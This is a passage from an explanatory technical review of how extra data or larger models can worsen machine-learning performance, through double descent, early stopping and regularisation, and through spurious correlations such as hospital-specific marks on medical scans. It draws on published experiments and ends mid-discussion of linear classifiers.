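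The clearest harm appeared in Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, trained to translate German into English. Models of various sizes trained on either 4,000 or 18,000 sentences. All trained for 80,000 steps, so they made fewer passes over the larger set. The larger set generally gave a lower test loss, but it also moved the peak in test loss towards larger models, so some intermediate models did worse with 4.5 times as much data. The comparison used test loss rather than translation quality.

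In other cases, more data didn't help. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with some random labels, using four times as many images didn't improve test error across a range of intermediate model sizes, though smaller and larger models benefited.

Random labels made the effect stronger. ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels showed a plateau near the threshold, which became a peak when the researchers gave some images wrong labels. But the translation data had no added noise, and a peak also appeared on CIFAR-100 with its original labels. The researchers think the underlying cause is a mismatch between the model and the task, and that label noise is one way to create it. If a fixed rule scrambled some labels in a way too complicated for the network to learn, those labels would be effectively random for the network and should produce the same peak, even though a perfect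 classifier could undo the scrambling.

They also combined five networks by majority vote, which helped most near the threshold. We would expect this if each network had fitted noise in its own way, since voting cancels errors that the networks don't share.

The threshold can be far from the number of parameters. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) reports experiments with a physical analog network of fixed size, trained on varying numbers of points. Its test loss peaked at only five training points, or 6.4 parameters per point. The loss penalised very wrong answers much more heavily than slightly wrong ones, and the peak came from a spike in how much the outputs varied. The classification itself got worse as the number of training points fell.

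### The argument over early stopping

*Deep double descent* (December 2019) started a debate on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. In *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, Hubinger (2019) explained the harm from extra data as a shift in the threshold. More examples take more capacity or more training to fit, so a model that easily fits a smaller dataset may no longer easily fit a larger one.

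A commenter called samsamoa replied that the effect appears only if developers train far longer than necessary, and that early stopping removes it. Samsamoa argued that since developers use early stopping in all realistic settings, performance always improves with more data and with larger models.

Evan Hubinger agreed that early stopping would plausibly remove the rise in error, but thought that double descent still showed something about inductive biases, which are a training procedure's tendencies to find some models rather than others when several fit the data equally well. In the linear example, with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, there are infinitely many exact fits, and gradient descent is biased towards the one with the smallest weights. With 1,000 examples there is only one exact fit, so the bias has no effect on the final weights. A larger model would again have many exact fits.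 Hubinger therefore thought that larger models perform better partly because of their inductive biases, and not only because they can fit more data.

samsamoa didn't deny that inductive biases matter, but objected to the idea of a sharp change at the threshold. On this view, greater capacity and better biases both improve performance smoothly across the whole range of model sizes. The two positions are largely compatible, because samsamoa was describing models stopped at their best point and Hubinger was explaining how models behave after they have fitted all their data.

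Shah doubted that double descent was real until he saw the new experiments. He still questioned how often it would occur in practice, since most of the results depended on added label noise and many of the ResNets were narrower than those normally used. He also expected powerful AI systems to have far more data than they could fit, and pointed out that even the largest GPT-2 model underfitted its training data. In the linear example, this corresponds to having many more examples than weights, where more data always helps.

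Shah also criticised the earlier neural-network experiments by Belkin and colleagues, who had first proposed double descent as a general phenomenon. Below the threshold, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, but above it they started from scratch. When they trained every network from scratch, accuracy at the threshold rose from about 80% to about 85%, and Shah thought the small remaining peak could be noise. This weakens one early piece of evidence but doesn't affect the linear calculation or the translation result.

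Shah also objected to the explanation on the grounds that if training favours models that generalise well, it should do so at the threshold too. The linear case answers this objection, because gradient descent favours small weights at every dataset size, but at the threshold only one set of weights fits all the labels, so training to the end must lead there. Shah suggested a similar answer, that each example removes one direction in which the weights could otherwise move freely. He found it harder to see how this could explain double descent over training time, for which the previous section gave an explanation based on fast and slow features.

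### What remains after early stopping

samsamoa made two claims, one about more data and one about larger models. The appendix to *Deep double descent* supports the first but contradicts the second.

For the Transformers that did worse with 18,000 sentences than with 4,000, the larger dataset was always better when training stopped at each model's best point, known as optimal early stopping. OpenAI's researchers observed no setting in which more data hurt under optimal early stopping, but they knew of no reason why it couldn't happen.

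Even with early stopping, a larger model can do worse than a smaller one. The researchers trained ResNet18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-100 with data augmentation and no added label noise. When they stopped each network at its best point, test error still showed double descent as width increased. The appendix also plots test error for a family of five-layer networks on CIFAR-100, but the researchers don't state whether the peak remains with early stopping.

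OpenAI's own summary of the work describes double descent as happening without early stopping or regularisation, which is closer to samsamoa's view and leaves out the ResNet exception. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) similarly argues that measures such as early stopping make double descent unlikely in practice. It suggests that this may be why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale generally don't find it.

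The way these studies measure performance may also hide the peak. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) recorded the lowest validation loss each model reached during training instead of its final loss. In one experiment, they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits on 10 to 60,000 distinct images. The lowest achievable loss fell as the number of images grew. If a model had reached a good loss and then got worse by fitting the noise, this measure would have kept the good loss.

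Bryant and Liu's formula for predicting loss includes an overfitting term, cN^γ/D^δ, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct examples and the other letters are positive constants. The term falls as D grows, so the formula can't predict harm from extra data. Yet it had the lowest typical prediction error in 16 of 18 tests against other formulas, on runs with more computing power or more data than those used to fit it. Any harm from more data at the best checkpoint must therefore have been small or rare in these experiments. The formula can predict that the best achievable loss gets worse as models grow, which happened with the digit images.

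Early stopping is especially important in diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained these models on n photographs of faces, with n from 512 to 8,192, and m noisy copies of each. In their mathematical analysis of a simplified model, test loss starts rising when the model's size is about n and peaks much later, at about n × m. Adding noisy copies therefore moves the peak but not the start of the rise. After the peak, the loss settles above its earlier minimum because the model comes closer to reproducing its training images.

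In ordinary regression, a much larger model can avoid the peak even if it trains to the end. Urfin and colleagues found that increasing size alone wasn't enough to do this for the diffusion models. When they stopped training early, both the peak and the high plateau disappeared, and the lowest test loss came from models with far more parameters than training images.

### When regularisation can guarantee improvement

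So far, the case for early stopping rests on experiments, but there is a proof for ridge regression, which the previous section showed to be closely related. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that with the best ridge penalty, an additional example never increases the expected error. This holds for any number of examples and inputs, any true weights and any level of noise.

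The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the inputs come from a bell curve with equal variance in every direction, and that the label is a linear function of the inputs plus noise with the same variance for every example. It also assumes that the developer uses the penalty strength that gives the lowest expected error, which is α = dσ²/‖β‖² when the penalty is added to the summed squared error. In the example with 1,000 weights, α is 10 at every dataset size.

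We can see why this works by looking at one direction at a time. If the model ignores a direction, its squared error there averages ‖β‖²/d, or 0.001. If it fits the direction completely, noise adds an error of σ²/s, which is more than 0.001 whenever s is below 10. With a penalty of 10, the average error is σ²/(s + 10), which is at most 0.001 however small s is, so it never exceeds the error from ignoring the direction. An additional example can't reduce s in any direction, so the total error can't rise.

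For large models, the formula in Nakkiran and colleagues' paper gives these errors for the same example:

| Examples (n) | Training to the end | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The penalty makes almost no difference at 500 examples, where even the weakest direction has an s of about 86. At 990 examples it cuts the error by 90%.

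Early stopping would prevent the harm in this example. According to the bound by Ali and colleagues in the previous section, gradient descent stopped at the best time has at most 1.22 times the error of the best ridge model. Its error is therefore at least 0.15 with 900 examples and at most about 0.12 with 990. The 90 extra examples help if the developer retunes the stopping time, so the jump from 0.19 to 1.00 comes from training too long. A validation curve would reveal this, because the error with 990 examples starts at 1.00, falls to 0.12 or less and climbs back to 1.00.

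Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, proved that, except in trivial cases, gradient descent without a penalty still never quite matches the best ridge model, no matter when it is stopped. With a penalty at least as large as the best one, the expected error falls with every step instead of following a U-shaped curve. Their proof assumes that the true weights don't favour any particular direction.

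### A case where the best stopping point isn't enough

The guarantee can fail when some examples are much noisier than others. Nakkiran and colleagues sketch a case with two weights. Half the examples involve only the first weight, whose true value is 1, and their labels have no noise. The other half involve only the second weight, whose true value is 0, and their labels are +10 or −10 at random.

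They use this case to explain a problem with ridge regression, but it also applies to early stopping. Suppose the developer knows the best stopping point for every dataset. A single training example has an even chance of being clean, and if it is, training to the end gives no excess error. If it is noisy, the best choice is not to train at all. Both weights then stay at zero, and the excess error is 0.5 because the first weight is wrong and matters for half of all new examples. The average excess error is therefore 0.25.

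With two examples, there is a 50% chance of getting one clean and one noisy. Gradient descent then fits both at the same rate, so the developer can't learn from the clean example without also fitting the noise in the other. The best choice is to stop after fitting about 1% of each, which leaves an excess error of about 0.495. There is a 25% chance that both examples are clean, with no excess error, and a 25% chance that both are noisy, with an excess error of 0.5. The average is about 0.37, so the second example makes the model worse even with perfect early stopping.

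This example disproves the claim that early stopping always makes more data helpful. The example is artificial, and the error would fall with enough data, but uneven noise is common in practice. Like the polynomials of Caruana and colleagues, the example shows that one stopping point may not suit every part of a task.

A ridge penalty has the same weakness. Nakkiran and colleagues checked a version in which only 2% of examples are noisy, with labels of ±20, and the developer chooses one penalty for each dataset size. The expected error, excluding unavoidable noise, rises from less than 0.157 with one example to more than 0.179 with two.

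Tuned penalties worked well in less contrived tests. In one test, half of 30 inputs had ten times the variance of the others. Without a penalty, the error peaked twice as the dataset grew, near 15 examples and at 30. With the best penalty for each dataset size, the error fell throughout. A tuned penalty also removed the rise in error for a simple classifier of clothing images. Nakkiran and colleagues tested neural networks on CIFAR-100, varying the model's size instead of the amount of data. With a tuned penalty, test error fell almost steadily as the model grew.

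They conjectured that the guarantee also holds for bell-curve inputs with unequal variances. Later work proved a version of this for large datasets and models, and *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) extended it to cases where the test data differ from the training data. The paper doesn't assume that the true relationship is linear, and it allows the link between inputs and labels to change between training and testing. It shows that the error with the best penalty doesn't rise as the number of examples grows relative to the number of input variables.

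That penalty has to be the best one for the new data, and it may differ from the best one for the original source. Patil and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits by removing some digits from the test data. The best penalty was 1.03 with all ten digits present, but fell to zero when they removed the threes and fours. When they also removed the twos, it became negative, so the best model had larger weights than ordinary regression would give it. A developer who tuned the penalty only on images from the original source could not detect this.

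## How can more data teach a model the wrong feature?

In the previous section, extra data did harm because the labels were noisy. Extra data can also do harm when every label is correct, by creating a correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature. This happens easily when a developer combines data from two sources.

### An example with two hospitals

Suppose hospital A gives a developer 1,000 chest scans, of which 5% show a disease. Every hospital's scans have recognisable marks, such as the lettering in the corner or the contrast its machines produce. If all the scans come from A, these marks can't help a model find the disease, because scans with and without the disease share them.

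Hospital B then adds 1,000 scans, 80% of them from diseased patients. The table compares two rules on the combined data. One labels a scan diseased if it comes from B, while the other is based on the appearance of the lungs and is right 85% of the time in every group.

| Group | Scans | Hospital rule | Lung rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, A | 50 | 0% | 85% |
| Healthy, A | 950 | 100% | 85% |
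| Diseased, B | 800 | 100% | 85% |
| Healthy, B | 200 | 0% | 85% |
| All | 2,000 | 87.5% | 85% |

The hospital rule is more accurate overall, and it would also be more accurate on a random validation split. But it misses every diseased patient at A and wrongly flags every healthy patient at B.

Training pushes a model to use the hospital's marks because they reduce the loss so much. With no information about a scan, a model does best by giving it a 42.5% chance of disease, for an average loss of 0.68. Using only the hospital, it can give 5% or 80%, and the average loss falls to 0.35.

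A model trained only on A might also miss many diseased patients, because calling every scan in A healthy is right 95% of the time. Missing these patients therefore does not prove that a model uses the hospital's marks.

### The same problem in real X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a real pair of hospitals much like A and B. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861.

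A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test data, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Networks trained on a single hospital's X-rays scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH. The combined network was therefore hardly any better at finding pneumonia within either hospital, and its high overall score depended on telling the hospitals apart. It scored higher than the single-hospital networks on X-rays from Indiana, although these included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

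To isolate the effect of the difference in disease rates, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every dataset, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
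| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the gap widened, the networks did better at the two familiar hospitals and worse in Indiana. Each Indiana score is uncertain, but the scores fall steadily in both directions from the balanced dataset. Zech and colleagues used early stopping with a patience of three epochs, but it didn't prevent this pattern.

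### Adding a second hospital in 108 settings

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding training data from a second hospital can make a model worse. They treated four public chest X-ray datasets, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images, as separate hospitals. They used nine yes-or-no labels: seven diseases, "any of these diseases" and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital and another on that hospital plus a second one. They compared the two networks' worst-group accuracy on test images from both hospitals, where the groups were diseased and healthy patients at each hospital. Four starting hospitals, three possible additions to each and nine labels gave 108 settings.

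Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of them, or 43%. One would expect accuracy to rise, since the test included the added hospital and the larger training set was therefore more like the test data. When Compton and colleagues cut the combined dataset to the size of the original, the share of declines rose to 51%. The extra examples had evidently been offsetting some of the harm from the changed mixture.

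Their main evidence for a spurious correlation is that, in 37 of the 47 declines, accuracy rose on the images that a rule based only on the hospital would get right and fell on those it would get wrong. If the networks had only become more likely to answer "healthy", accuracy would have risen on healthy patients at both hospitals and fallen on diseased patients at both. That shift may explain some of the other ten declines.

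The networks could have used the hospital as a cue. Compton and colleagues fed the internal representations of networks trained only to predict disease to a simple classifier, which identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals that the network had never seen in training. Another network, trained to recognise hospitals, could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only the central 8 × 8 pixels of an image. Cropping out the lettering in the corners would therefore not remove the cue.

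Adding data from another hospital almost always improved detection of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but usually worsened detection of pneumonia, even though the rates of both diseases differed greatly between hospitals. Pneumonia is harder to detect, and Compton and colleagues suggest that a network may rely more on identifying the hospital when the signs of disease are weak. For most diseases, the harm was also greater when the added hospital had a lower rate of the disease than the original one.

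These results don't rule out bad stopping as a contributing cause. Compton and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) averaged over the diseased and healthy classes. They acknowledge that choosing by worst-group accuracy might have improved the two-hospital networks. The 43% therefore reflects ordinary practice, and some of those networks may have had a better checkpoint earlier in training.

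### Balancing the hospitals

The obvious remedy is to give both hospitals the same disease rate in the training data, so that the hospital no longer predicts the label. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images, usually of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower rate. In the invented example, A's disease rate would have to rise to 80%, so the developer could keep only 12 or 13 of A's 950 healthy scans and would lose almost half of the combined data.

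Balancing the data improved results in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a hospital had done harm, but the balanced data beat the original hospital's data alone in only 33 of the 47. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 settings where adding a hospital had helped.

Part of the problem is the lost data. When Compton and colleagues kept the dataset the same size, the share of settings with a decline fell from 27% to 16%. Another possible reason is that balancing removes the link between hospital and disease across the whole dataset but may leave one among images that look alike. Suppose fluid in the lungs makes an image brighter, and so do B's machines. Among equally bright images, those from A are then more likely to show fluid, so knowing the hospital still helps predict the disease.

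### Adding only diseased patients

Developers often have too few positive cases and may look elsewhere for more. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested this with mammograms from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador. They added abnormal mammograms from a Chinese collection, a collection of scanned films, or both, while all the normal ones still came from the screening programme. On test images from the programme, AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with the Chinese images, 0.640 with the films and 0.620 with both.

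They attribute the decline mainly to differences between the datasets, which they think made the classifier rely more on an image's source and less on signs of disease. A classifier using the same image representation could identify the source almost perfectly. But another of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. When they tested the classifiers on data in which all the outside mammograms were abnormal, AUC was only about 0.65. A classifier that relied on the source should have done very well there, as the two-hospital network of Zech and colleagues did.

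At least two other causes are possible. The outside collections mostly show clear cancers, whereas findings in screening are often subtle, so the classifier may have learned to look for the wrong kind of abnormality. Each training batch also had a fixed number of abnormal images, so outside images probably replaced local ones. The experiment shows that the added data did harm, but not that a shortcut was responsible.

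### Weighing more examples against a worse match

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe a trade-off that applies whether or not there is a shortcut. More examples usually help, but examples from a new source can make the training data less like the data the model will meet. Suppose a developer has n₁ examples from a source at distance δ₁ from the target, and fills the dataset up to n examples from a source at distance δ₂. If distances simply averaged, the combined dataset's distance from the target would be

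(n₁/n) × δ₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × δ₂

With 1,000 examples at distance 0.1 and the rest at distance 0.5, the average distance is 0.30 for 2,000 examples and 0.42 for 5,000. Real measures of distance don't average this simply, but Shen and colleagues prove that the distance grows if the new source is sufficiently far from the target. A greater distance raises an upper limit on the expected error, so the added data can make the model worse but won't necessarily do so.

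They tested the trade-off by predicting deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training patients from each. The same added data could improve predictions at one hospital and worsen them at another. For example, adding patients from hospital 443 raised AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

To help developers choose between data sources, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The more easily it does so, the more the hospitals differ. This measure correlated weakly (−0.30) with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at the other, but differences in age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

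A source that improves overall performance can still harm a subgroup. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues think small groups are the likely reason for the decline.

A follow-up, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), looked for ways to predict how added data would affect each ethnic group. Neither choosing the source with the most patients from the group nor choosing the one with the most similar patients reliably helped. Accuracy was more closely related to the gap between how often the model predicted the outcome in a group and how often it occurred. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that predicts death for 10% of a group in which 4% die must be wrong about at least 6% of the group.

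Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining added data with calibration, which adjusts a finished model's probabilities to match the observed rates. Added data can make a model worse simply by shifting its predicted probabilities toward the wrong disease rate. In that case, recalibrating the model may be enough, without changing the features it uses.

### Why larger models can rely more on the spurious feature

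Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that larger models can do worse on rare groups, even though a large network can fit every training example, including the exceptions to the spurious feature. One of their tasks was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. They gave every combination of hair colour and gender equal total weight in the loss, so that each error on a rare group counted more.

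The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. As the networks grew, training error reached zero and average test error fell, but worst-group error rose above 60%. The large networks had fitted the blond men in the training set without learning to recognise new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours the solution that requires the least memorisation. In the two-hospital example, the hospital rule gets 250 of the 2,000 scans wrong and the lung rule gets 300 wrong. A large model can reach zero training error with either rule by memorising the exceptions, so it would learn the hospital rule, which has fewer. A small model can't memorise either set of exceptions, and if the rare groups have extra weight, the lung rule gives it a lower loss.

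Extra weight doesn't help a large model in the same way, because once the model fits every example, its error on them is zero whatever their weights. More data from the common groups can make the problem worse. For example, another 1,000 healthy patients from A would add about 150 exceptions to the lung rule and none to the hospital rule.

Discarding data can reverse the preference. If the developer cuts each of the four groups to 50 scans, the size of the smallest, the hospital rule has 100 exceptions and the lung rule only 30. Sagawa and colleagues did the same with CelebA, keeping 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the images. Its average error was about the same, at 11.1% compared with 11.3%.

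Simulations support this explanation. Larger models no longer did worse on rare groups when all the groups were the same size, or when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with noise. They also proved that the effect can occur in a linear model, but the proof assumes that at most about one example in 2,000 contradicts the spurious feature. The experiments used small networks by today's standards. Stronger regularisation also reduced the large networks' worst-group error, but raised their average error somewhat.

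Adding data from the larger class isn't always harmful, however. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes an experiment with tissue images in which one hospital supplied 90% of the 100 positive examples but only 10% of the negative ones. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the classifier relied partly on the hospital. Adding a moderate number of negatives raised the average accuracy across groups, and accuracy fell again only when negatives outnumbered positives by 30 to 1. A likely reason for the early gain is that a tenth of the added negatives came from that hospital, contradicting the rule that its images are positive.

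### Which extra data help

The most useful additions are examples in which the core and spurious features predict different answers. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game that rewards a model for getting its character to a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the character usually ran past it to the end of the level.

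More levels of the same kind don't solve this problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a model trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always on the right. It reached the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a character that moved right at random. The training levels had many layouts, but none showed whether the reward came from the coin or from reaching the end.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in up to 20% of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the character ran past the coin, and higher percentages reduced it further. In a similar experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the model to find them anywhere.

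Other tasks need more varied training data. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a model to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The model kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Adding more sources doesn't guarantee this kind of variety. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examined OXE, a large collection of robot datasets, and found little variety within each dataset and wide gaps between them. If each laboratory records its own tasks against its own background, a model can identify the task from the background, just as it can identify the hospital from the marks on a scan. Recording the same tasks against several backgrounds would help more.

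All these examples target known spurious features, but developers often don't know which ones a model uses. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether training against some spurious features protects a model from others. They collected 124 kinds of misleading cue, such as ski poles that lead a model to say a walking person is skiing. Each kind had one real photograph and ten generated ones. They fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, and tested them on kinds of cue that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The table gives percentage accuracy on real photographs with misleading cues and on ordinary questions.

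| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, misleading | Llama, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Real misleading photographs | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated misleading images | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated and ordinary | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

Training on the generated misleading images helped far more than training on the same number of ordinary questions, even though the test used different cues. But it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 percentage points for Qwen and nearly 17 for Llama. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on shortcuts to answer some of the ordinary questions correctly.

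The fine-tuning data may also have taught the models a new shortcut. In every misleading image, the cue suggested a wrong answer, so a model could improve by learning to avoid the most obvious answer, which is usually right in ordinary images. Adding ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data, which would make that shortcut less useful, recovered about half of the lost accuracy in both models.

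## Why can a validation curve miss a wrong feature?

Developers usually judge a training run by its validation curve, but the curve can improve while the model learns a wrong feature. In the two-hospital example, the hospital rule would have beaten the lung rule on a random validation split. The same can happen whenever the validation and training data come from the same source and the spurious feature predicts the label throughout that source.

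### Why learning the feature lowers validation error

Under the formal definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a spurious feature helps predict the label in the training data even when the core feature is already known. The same is true in validation data from the same source, so the model that predicts those data best uses both features.

Suppose the cow-or-camel classifier can identify the animal by its shape in only 90% of photographs, because some animals are blurred or half hidden. The ground indicates the right animal in 95%, and the two cues' errors are independent. The table compares the best model that uses shape alone with the best model that uses both cues. The farm is the one in dry country, where every animal is a cow on sand.

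| Model | Validation loss | Validation accuracy | Farm loss | Farm accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.33 | 90% | 0.33 | 90% |
| Shape and ground | 0.12 | 95% | 1.54 | 0% |

When shape and ground disagree, the ground is more often right, so the second model follows the ground and labels every cow on the farm a camel. Learning to use the ground cuts the validation loss by almost two thirds, so early stopping would favour the checkpoints that had learned to do so.

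If shape identified every animal correctly, the ground would add nothing once the model had learned shape, and a model based on shape would have a lower validation error than one based on the ground. But the difference would come entirely from the 5% of photographs with unusual ground. If the collection had no such photographs, the two models would get the same validation score.

We would therefore not expect a stable spurious feature to cause a lasting rise in error on same-source data. Such a rise usually comes from overfitting or a problem with the training procedure, such as steps that are too large, though there are some exceptions.

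A small validation set can contain unusually many or few exceptions by chance. Out of 100 photographs, about five should have misleading ground, but the number could easily be two or nine. If the set has many exceptions, learning to rely on the ground can raise validation error even though it lowers error across the source as a whole.

Another is a correlation that exists only in the training sample, such as a watermark that happens to appear only on the training photographs of camels. Learning it is overfitting, as with the speck of dust, and validation photographs of cows with watermarks will expose the mistake. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found a chance correlation in a sample of 1,000 microscope images of tissue. A black bar covered part of a few images, all of which happened to show healthy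 tissue. When a chance correlation runs through the whole sample, a validation set taken from that sample won't reveal it.

Overconfidence can also raise validation loss while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model relies only on the ground and assigns a probability of 0.95 to the answer the ground suggests. Its validation accuracy is 95% and its loss is 0.20. If the model then memorises the exceptions in the training set, further training can push the probability on other photographs to 0.999. Accuracy stays at 95%, but the loss rises to 0.35 because of the wrong feature and overfitting together.

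Validation data from a different source will help only if the correlation is absent there. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined question-answering datasets that researchers had used to test models on unfamiliar data. Models trained on these datasets also relied on shortcuts. This suggests that the datasets contain the same kinds of shortcut as the original training data, so a model could do well on them by using those shortcuts.

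### High validation scores on breast scans

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, showed how large the gap between validation and test scores can be on real medical images. They used MRI scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients and trained networks to recognise which slices contained a tumour. They chose the training and validation images so that slices with and without tumours always differed in a second property. In one version, slices with tumours came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and slices without tumours came from 3-tesla scanners. The test set came from 150 randomly chosen patients, so the property no longer indicated whether a slice contained a tumour.

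They trained each network for 50 epochs with many combinations of settings and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. These are the results for ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet18:

| Property tied to the label | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (600 training patients) | 80% | 76% | 82% |
| Type of surgery | 53% | 70% | 74% |
| Ethnicity | 97% | 85% | 72% |
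| Menopause | 91% | 85% | 71% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 99% | 52% |
| Image upright or flipped | 99% | 100% | 52% |

A developer who saw only the validation scores would choose the two worst models. People can't tell the 1.5-tesla images from the 3-tesla ones by eye, so looking through the scans wouldn't reveal the problem either.

The weaker correlations had a smaller effect in the same direction. The ethnicity network, trained on 200 patients, was 14 percentage points more accurate on validation data than a network trained on 150 randomly chosen patients, but 5 points less accurate on test data. Type of surgery seems to have been too hard to detect in the images to serve as a shortcut.

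Won and colleagues repeated the experiments on field strength and image orientation ten times with different patients. Validation accuracy reached about 100% within the first few epochs, while test accuracy stayed at about 50%. This suggests that no earlier checkpoint would have been much better. The design is extreme, however, because the spurious feature matched the label in every training and validation image. Real collections usually contain some exceptions, and a developer who knows which images they are can check accuracy on them separately.

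### Too few exceptions to check

Delzer and Bender tested whether checking the exceptions works when data are scarce. In several of their datasets, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 98% of images. They trained ResNet-18 on 800 images and used another 200 for validation. The exceptions formed two rare groups, each with eight training images and two validation images.

The table compares ordinary validation accuracy with accuracy averaged over the four groups, which gives rare groups as much weight as common ones. All figures are percentages.

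| Task | Spurious feature | Validation accuracy | Validation, group average | Test, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the square bright or dark? | Background brightness | 97.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Is the person smiling? | Strength of a watermark | 94.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 |
| Is the person blond? | Gender | 92.0 | 71.4 | 72.7 |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour tint from the hospital | 99.0 | 75.0 | 55.3 |

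The group average indicated the problem reasonably well on the first three tasks, but it was almost 20 points too high on the cancer task. When a group has two images, one lucky correct guess raises that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

The problem got worse when Delzer and Bender tried to correct the networks and used the group average to choose between settings. A model that is right on 30% of a rare group has a 9% chance of classifying both of the group's validation images correctly, so a developer who tries dozens of settings may well find one that passes by luck. One correction method removes the direction associated with the spurious feature from the network's internal representation, at a layer the developer must choose. On a version of the blond-hair task with one rare group, layer 1 scored best on the validation images, but layer 6 scored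 best on the test set. On the simple task with squares, the same layer was best on both, probably because two squares represent their group much better than two faces do.

### Would stopping earlier help?

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) give reasons to doubt that training for less time will keep a model from depending on the wrong feature. They studied linear classifiers on tasks where the core feature alone is enough to label every example correctly, and found two ways training can still lead them to rely on a spurious feature.

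The first is called geometric skew. When a linear model can classify the training data perfectly, long training tends to move it towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of the right answer.

Suppose each image has a shape value that is positive for cows and negative for camels, with a larger magnitude for a clearer animal. Its ground value is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The least clear of the many animals on their usual ground has a shape value of magnitude 0.1. The least clear of the few on unusual ground has a magnitude of 0.5, because a small group is less likely to include a very unclear animal.

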